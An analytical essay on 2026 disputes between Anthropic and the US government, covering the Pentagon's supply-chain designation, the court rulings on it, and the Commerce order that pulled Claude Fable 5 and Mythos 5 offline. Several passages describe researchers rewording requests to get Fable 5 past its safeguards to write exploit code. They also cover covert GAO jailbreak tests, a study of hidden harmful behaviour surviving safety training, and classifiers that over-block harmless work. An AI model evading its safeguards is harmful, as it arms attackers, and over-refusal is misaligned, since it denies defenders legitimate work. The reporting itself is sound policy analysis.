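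The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a question about citizenship to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Evidence showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back, although it thought the law allowed such a question. The Court accepted that officials often have unstated political reasons as well, but Ross lost because his explanation did not fit the evidence of how he had made the decision.

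The First Amendment provides another test for a company that thinks officials punished it for speaking. The company must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

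This rule goes back to a 1977 case about an Ohio teacher whose school board refused to renew his contract. The board gave two reasons: he had told a radio station about a staff dress code, and he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected only the first. The Supreme Court held that the board should win if it would have dropped him for the gestures alone, and the board eventually won.

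Judges are reluctant to question the stated reasons for security decisions, because officials need speed and secrecy, must act on predictions that nobody can prove in advance, and answer for the consequences of mistakes. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries despite Trump's remarks about Muslims, because a security purpose could plausibly explain the policy. Such deference gives an official with a grudge an incentive to present it as a security concern. But the Court has also held that judges must decide for themselves what the First Amendment protects, even when the government cites security.

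### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

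In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He did not oppose the weapons in principle, but argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them.

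Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither of the uses Anthropic's exceptions ruled out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the exceptions would hardly have constrained the military, and Anthropic would have lost little by dropping them. Reed Albergotti of Semafor called the company's predicament "a self-inflicted wound", partly on the grounds that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon was already illegal and so could not be a lawful use.

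The last round of talks suggests that the difference between the two sides' terms was real. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic, describes a Pentagon demand to analyse commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. The government can often buy such data legally without a warrant. The phrase "all lawful uses" would have covered that work, while Anthropic's exception might have prohibited it.

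An American raid in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, worsened relations. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that the military had used Claude, and that the Pentagon claimed an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied. An official acknowledged to Axios that the fight was also a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes a senior defence official promising to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

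Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X.

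On Friday morning Trump reportedly told Hegseth that he had already prepared a post attacking Anthropic. Hegseth's team was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate" that would have let the Pentagon weaken its commitments. By the afternoon the two sides disagreed only about commercial data. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under foreign surveillance law if the government made a binding promise not to use Claude on commercial data about Americans, but the Pentagon refused.

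At 3:47 p.m., with talks still under way, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* points out that, read literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. Yet Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

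Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under both title 10 and title 41. It was based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Michael on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum, and the two had a rough framework within a day. They settled the last details at about 10 p.m. on the Friday. Earlier that week Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

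OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", but said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI kept the right to build its own technical safeguards and would supply its models only through the cloud, which it said ruled out their use in autonomous weapons. Anthropic had rejected the cloud as a solution because drones can connect to distant data centres. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, noted that a promise not to "direct" such weapons might still allow a model to be part of one.

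Duffy points out that OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. The Pentagon therefore accepted a supplier that could leave and whose safeguards might make a model refuse a task. Such a safeguard is more likely to interrupt an operation than a contract clause that the supplier cannot enforce remotely. The deal weakens the claim that the Pentagon was mainly worried about reliability. It fits better with a dispute over who sets the limits on the military's use of AI, since OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted that the law does.

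OpenAI also said publicly that its rival Anthropic should not be designated, and that it had told the government so. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle the matter without legal action. The designation went ahead anyway. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI's objection may have been sincere, since a power used against Anthropic could later be used against OpenAI, but OpenAI made it after securing the agreement that made Anthropic easier to replace.

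Amodei worked with Altman at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic, and the two are bitter rivals. Michael, a former Uber executive, knew both from Silicon Valley, and unnamed sources told the Times that he came to favour Altman. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump.

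OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC. But the Pentagon could have found a willing supplier without favouring OpenAI, because xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level by mid-February. Michael's preference might explain how quickly OpenAI got its deal, but it does little to explain why Anthropic's talks failed.

### The best case for each side

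The government can make a strong case without accusing Anthropic of bad intentions. Commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Congress and the courts decide which uses of force are lawful, and a supplier that adds its own limits answers to neither voters nor soldiers. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, but commanders cannot wait for a phone call while a missile is in the air. Claude was also the only model available in the military's classified systems, so the department could not quickly switch. After Anthropic's August court victory, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued similarly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, faulted the court for discounting the uncertainty that arises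 when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic's best argument is that manufacturers routinely state what their products are not fit for. Its limits on Claude's use were in the contract, and the military had worked under them for two years. If the department no longer liked them, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to catch saboteurs, who do not usually state their objections openly, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also could not withdraw Claude in the middle of a mission, because it has no access to a model once it is installed on the military's systems.

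The Pentagon's and Anthropic's arguments conflict less than their public quarrel suggested. Both are consistent with the Pentagon ending the contract. It is harder to settle whether the government had grounds to go further.

### The evidence of a threat

The table compares the evidence that each side put before the courts.

| Feared threat | Government's evidence | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
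| Anthropic alters Claude or switches it off during an operation | Michael's assertion, with no technical explanation | It cannot see, change or shut down an installed model |
| A new version contains hidden changes | AI models are opaque, so tests may miss them | The department tests each version and decides when to install it |
| Claude refuses a task | In 2025 it refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem |
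| Anthropic interferes with an operation | An executive questioned one use of Claude in a conversation with another contractor | Amodei had told the department that the company did not object |

The government abandoned the first claim. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off, but his second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. That risk is real, as Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden harmful behaviour through safety training. But it applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

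The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had ever attempted sabotage. It was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. The Justice Department also told the California court that the title 10 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An agency that seriously expected Claude to insert malicious code would hardly leave contractors free to use it this way.

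Secrecy does not explain the lack of evidence, because the government filed its entire administrative record publicly.

### Two courts on one set of facts

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On the retaliation claim, the government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern in two years of working under the same restrictions. Hegseth first raised the possibility of a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. His post and Michael's memo complained about Anthropic's public stance, and Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

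Lin also cited the census case in finding that the security explanation appeared to be a pretext. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, did it himself. He then told Amodei that a deal was close, although he had just called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with the model whatever the contract said, which weakens any reply that a new contract would have removed the threat.

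Some of Lin's other evidence is weaker. She thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, since one treats Anthropic as essential and the other as dangerous. But a military can reasonably fear a supplier because it depends on that supplier. Lin also cited the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but these may show only that officials found the model too useful to ignore.

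The D.C. Circuit upheld the title 41 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging or controlling a product. On this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains.

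The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that the company's advocacy had no connection with it (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It is plausible that the refusal prompted the designation, since the refusal came first and Hegseth had tied his threat to it, but the finding about advocacy is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo.

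Anthropic did not get the notice and the chance to respond that title 41 normally requires. The majority considered the omission harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision, but if that is true, it supports Lin's view that he had decided in advance.

The judges divided only partly along party lines. Lin is a Biden appointee, and Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, are Trump appointees. But Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented. She thought that title 41, like title 10, requires malicious intent.

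The title 41 designation therefore stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the title 10 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Federal agencies other than the Pentagon may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

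By early December the full court had not announced a decision on Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely grant rehearings.

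### Which motive would have been enough

If Hegseth was both worried about relying on Claude and furious with Amodei, one can separate the motives by asking what he would have done with only one of them. The answer differs for each measure the government took.

The worry alone would have been enough to end Anthropic's contract. In January, Hegseth had told his whole department to insist on "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not have met that condition even if it had refused politely instead of publicly.

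It might also have been enough to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor. Claude reached the military's classified systems through another company, Palantir, so ending the direct contract would not have removed it. Axios called the designation a blunt tool but arguably the best one available for this purpose. But Michael's memo did not mention subcontractors as a reason, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules offer ways to deal with them. This reason is plausible, but there is little evidence that it was Hegseth's in March.

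The worry that Claude might fail in combat cannot explain the other two measures. It gives the Federal Housing Finance Agency no reason to stop using Claude, and it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to buy Claude for its accounts department. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on commercial activity. Trump and Hegseth must have had another motive for these measures. Their posts suggest it was anger at the company's politics and its public refusal, and the company's hiring of former Biden officials may have added to that anger.

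The administration probably would not have broken with Anthropic in February out of anger alone; it also needed the company's refusal as an occasion. It had resented Anthropic since at least the previous summer, yet the Pentagon gave the company a contract and kept negotiating.

Bargaining is a third possible motive. If officials wanted to warn OpenAI and Google against refusing, they had a reason to punish Anthropic harshly and publicly even if they neither thought it dangerous nor disliked Amodei. That would explain why the measures went so far beyond removing Claude. This motive would not help the government in court, because a security label used to warn other companies is still a pretext.

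The best test of the security explanation would be to compare Anthropic with a company that refused quietly, but there is no close match. OpenAI and Google had not agreed to unrestricted classified use by mid-February either, and Hegseth did not threaten to designate them. But they were still negotiating, and the military did not yet depend on them for classified work. Internal records could help more, because the security explanation would be much more credible if officials had analysed the risk of relying on Claude before the quarrel became public. The earliest supporting document the government produced is a contractor's due diligence report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described.

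## A warning from an investor and rival: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Officials acted a day after Amazon told them that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells access to its models and builds models that compete with them.

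### The quarrel over access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes 12 launch partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, and about 40 American software companies that joined later.

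Anthropic then gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarises a Washington Post article, Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 other organisations already had access. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that the company took several days to name them and that the administration began reviewing export controls in the meantime.

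One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic cut off the carrier's access days before the June order. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without any such threat.

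The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning may only have sped up a decision that was already likely. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose account makes Amazon look less responsible. Both sides confirmed the dispute over the Korean company to Axios, but the NSA claim comes from the Post's unnamed sources.

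### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

Amazon's researchers found that rewording their requests could get Fable 5 to do security work it was supposed to refuse. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

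On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he raised it on a call with White House officials about something else, and that they advised him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He spoke to Bessent the same day. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked Amazon about Fable 5 before the call.

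At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Their names and what they said are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had found anything themselves or were repeating Amazon's claim.

On Friday 12 June Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and others to decide what to do. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with officials. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

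The two sides disagree about much of what happened that day. The table draws on Axios, Cai and Haslett, and Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government cleared the release? | Anthropic did not honour the June executive order on testing | It had explicit approval; a source close to it said only that officials did not object |
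| When did talks begin? | Officials spent hours with the company from early Friday | Officials asked for Amodei around noon and reached him within 75 minutes |
| Where was Amodei? | At a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false" |
| What did the company learn? | – | Only that there was a "national security threat" |
| Did Amodei refuse to act? | Yes, he would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the models | The company did not refuse to resolve it |

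Officials who raised no objection may not have judged the safeguards at all, so their silence doesn't mean they approved. The accounts of Amodei's refusal conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that he defended the safeguards and left the models online, and he could have done that while still being willing to fix the problem.

At President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei to announce export controls. His letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions.

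When Amodei called back to say the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick had in effect used export law to recall a product, even from Americans, whom the order did not cover.

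### The talks and the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. Amazon had withdrawn from the discussions by then. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Talks resumed, and Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI rejected the first changes as inadequate, so the company made more. On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

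The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic made four commitments as well:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
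- It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is unclear how much of this the government demanded. Lutnick's letter mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate, and Anthropic says some of the commitments continue existing work.

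### Why Amazon spoke up

Fortune (2026) puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed, while Herrera and Nolan put it at $13 billion or more. The figures would be consistent if Amazon had already paid $5 billion of the new commitment. Fortune also reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the latest quarter. Amazon also earns money when customers use Claude through its cloud service, though some of those customers might otherwise choose Amazon's own models.

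Deliberately attacking Anthropic would have been an expensive way for Amazon to win those customers. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If, for illustration, Amazon owned a tenth of the company, each 1% fall in that valuation would reduce the value of its stake by almost $1 billion. Amazon's own models were unlikely to earn that much from Fable 5's absence, especially since customers could switch to OpenAI or to Anthropic's remaining models.

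Another possible commercial motive is that Amazon had reason to please an administration that regulates it and buys its services. It might have expected officials to demand a repair rather than a shutdown, and a repair would have done the company little harm. Nothing published shows that Jassy reasoned this way.

There is more evidence for a sincere warning. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. A company trying to hurt a rival would be less likely to do either. Amazon also had an interest in security, because hackers with a better tool would attack its cloud and customers. But the account of what Amazon did comes largely from people familiar with the company, who had reason to present it favourably after employees began joking that it had "snitched".

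Herrera and Nolan write that the crackdown was triggered "almost by accident", because Jassy brought up the finding on a call about something else. That may explain when the warning reached the White House, but not why he gave it. He may have been sincerely worried and not expected a shutdown, though he almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms.

The available evidence suggests that Amazon most likely gave a sincere warning and did not expect the result. Nobody can judge the other companies' motives without knowing who they were. If one of them was a developer with no stake in Anthropic, it could have gained customers from the shutdown without losing money on an investment.

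### The government's case

The government could rely on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with safeguards. If the safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use the model without them. A small gap in them could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, so officials did not consider them national security threats.

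Officials also had some reason to distrust Anthropic's decisions about access after the company added 50 organisations to the list they had approved. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one official told Axios. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor, which published the story, could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks, and Gizmodo suggests the story was about the Korean company.

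The order's scope fits these concerns about access better than it fits Amazon's finding. Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to chosen partners. Commerce may have restricted both simply because they share an underlying model. But it then let Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two, return first, to a list of approved organisations, which is what an agency worried mainly about who was using the technology would do.

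On the Friday, officials could not be sure how much of Mythos's abilities Amazon's method would unlock. If it unlocked them all, even a few days of delay could have let criminals use them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests.

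That evaluation is hard to trust fully because the results are not public and officials had only about a day between Jassy's warning and the order. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, although they normally review licence applications. Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence and does not require the other departments' agreement. Just Security, a website on national security law, notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China.

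CAISI's role is also disputed. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could still have rejected the first changes if it considered the safeguards good overall but wanted the gap closed. In that case, a worldwide shutdown was a severe response to the gap.

### The case against the order

Anthropic argued that Amazon had found a minor problem. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a dangerous one has to look very safe to get through. It said Amazon's method had unlocked one of these harmless tasks, not the attack skills that the safeguards are meant to block. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the flaws involved were already known and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.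 It warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, since nobody has safeguards that cannot be bypassed.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, namely finding a flaw, fixing it and checking the fix. A model that refuses such requests is less useful to defenders, while attackers can use foreign models that American orders cannot restrict. She and other security specialists signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls.

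Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for reporting software flaws and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. A request with a defensive purpose can also still be harmful, because code that checks whether a repair works can sometimes be used to attack a system that hasn't been repaired.

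She was still unhappy after the models returned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier interrupts routine defensive work and that every American developer now faces pressure to add similar restrictions. If she is right, the order made many defenders less secure in order to close a gap that attackers did not need.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems, particularly those that people use only over the internet. He thought the order might also violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as a form of speech.

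The regulation cited in the letter partly supports this view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the provision concerns military intelligence users from countries including Russia and China, yet Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. It also questions whether access counts as a deemed export, because users receive answers, not the model itself. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can train a copy on enough of those answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later.

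Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block a model, through a fair process based on technical evidence. Bullock's argument is also about legal authority, so the order could have been unlawful even if the danger was real.

### Whether other models could do the same

A simple test of the order is whether the government treated similar models alike. Anthropic repeated Amazon's tasks on models already public. A dash in the table means Anthropic did not name the model in that part of its results.

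| Model | Found the same flaws | Wrote the same exploit demonstration | Restricted in response to Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.4 and four older Claude models | – | Yes | No |

These are Anthropic's own results, and it had a strong incentive to find that other models could do the same. But Moussouris also said that other frontier models would find the same flaws, and anyone with access to the models and Amazon's paper can repeat the test. If the results are right, the order failed as a response to Amazon's specific finding, because removing Fable 5 did not take the demonstrated ability away from anyone.

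The government's best reply is that it restricted Fable 5 because a more capable model had safeguards that could be bypassed, not because of the few flaws Amazon's researchers found. That is a reasonable standard, but Amazon's test does not show whether Fable 5 failed it. According to Moussouris, the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Weaker models could find these too, so finding them is weak evidence that the method unlocks what only Mythos can do.

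A better test would use tasks that weaker models usually fail. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 80 of 100 difficult hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 30. If Fable 5 solves 32 after the bypass, the bypass gives an attacker almost nothing new. If it solves 75, the safeguards have mostly failed, and the government would have good reason to act even though GPT-5.5 can do some of the same work.

The government's later treatment of OpenAI counts against the idea that it was simply punishing Anthropic. OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, went through a government preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. OpenAI's president was one of Trump's largest donors, but this did not exempt the company. However, OpenAI negotiated before release, while Anthropic lost a product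 customers were already using. Anthropic's poor relations with officials could still explain why they gave it 90 minutes.

### How officials could use a competitor's report

Jassy's call was more a report of a security flaw than lobbying, since nothing published suggests that he asked for Fable 5's removal. Lobbyists ask officials for a decision, while a company that reports a flaw gives them a factual claim to check. A call can do both if the caller describes a flaw and then recommends a ban. Officials should judge a recommendation partly by the caller's interests, but whether a flaw is real doesn't depend on who reports it.

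If every model has weaknesses of this kind, a true report about one model can still mislead, because it mainly shows which model somebody chose to test. Companies have more reason to test a rival's product than to publicise flaws in their own. Officials who restrict whatever model they hear about would therefore penalise the developers whose competitors watch them most closely.

Ignoring competitors would be a mistake too, because they have the skills, the computing power and often the access to find problems that a government misses. Officials could use their reports more safely with a procedure like this:

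1. The company sends CAISI a written report with everything needed to repeat the test, and declares its financial interests in the developer and in the developer's rivals.
2. CAISI passes the report to the developer immediately and gives it a fixed time to reply.
3. CAISI repeats the test on the accused model and on comparable models, including the reporting company's own.
4. Officials compare the results with a threshold they set beforehand, restrict every model that crosses it, and give written reasons.
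5. If officials see evidence of an imminent attack, they may suspend a model first, but the suspension ends after a few days unless they complete the other steps.

Comparing models need not take long. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reported that GPT-5.5 could match what Amazon had shown. CAISI might have needed the weekend to confirm this and test the models on harder tasks. If it had found that the bypass exposed Mythos's attack capabilities, the order would have been much better justified.

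The threshold is the hardest part. Anthropic proposes to score a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion. It would probably have scored higher on the last, because the method was simple.

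Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They know the technology, but each could report a rival or be reported by one, and together they could set a threshold that their own models easily pass. CAISI should therefore choose the threshold itself and also test it on smaller developers' models. A company that had to publish its declaration of interests along with the flaw might not report the flaw at all, so CAISI could keep the report confidential until the developer has fixed the problem.

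## Whether the security problem is dealt with

Amazon's motives for reporting Fable 5 do not settle whether the government's response made anyone safer. Officials can do a friend a favour and still deal with a real threat, or act honestly and leave it untouched. It is reasonable to call a security problem addressed if the answer to four questions is yes:

1. Did officials state the threat specifically?
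2. Did a competent body examine it?
3. Did the measure fit the threat and apply to every comparable product?
4. Did anyone check afterwards?

### Objections to the four questions

Analysts can investigate a claimed security threat only if the claim specifies who could do what harm, and how. For example, they can investigate the claim that Chinese developers would train military models on H200 chips, but not the bare claim that a model is a national security threat.

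Officials can put a threat in writing for the company concerned, a judge or the intelligence committees of Congress without publishing it, even when a precise statement may expose a source or show attackers which safeguard fails. They can also publish a finding and withhold the dangerous part, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did in November 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in covert tests and obtained information useful for an attack. The GAO published that result but not the prompts.

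Some good answers to the security problem will stay secret, and outsiders cannot tell these from missing answers. The fair verdict in such cases is "not shown" rather than "no". A "yes" is not justified either if officials let nobody outside their own chain of command see the answer.

A competent body needs technical skill and the freedom to reach conclusions its superiors dislike. It has to examine the security problem before the government decides, except in an emergency, when a temporary restriction can come first. A harder difficulty is that the people who know frontier models best work for the companies. Their engineers can supply and explain the evidence, but someone outside the companies has to judge it.

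The third question requires only a good reason to treat one product differently. Officials can start with one model, since waiting until they can restrict every dangerous model would protect nobody in the meantime. Being the most capable model is a good reason to be restricted first, but having happened to be reported is not.

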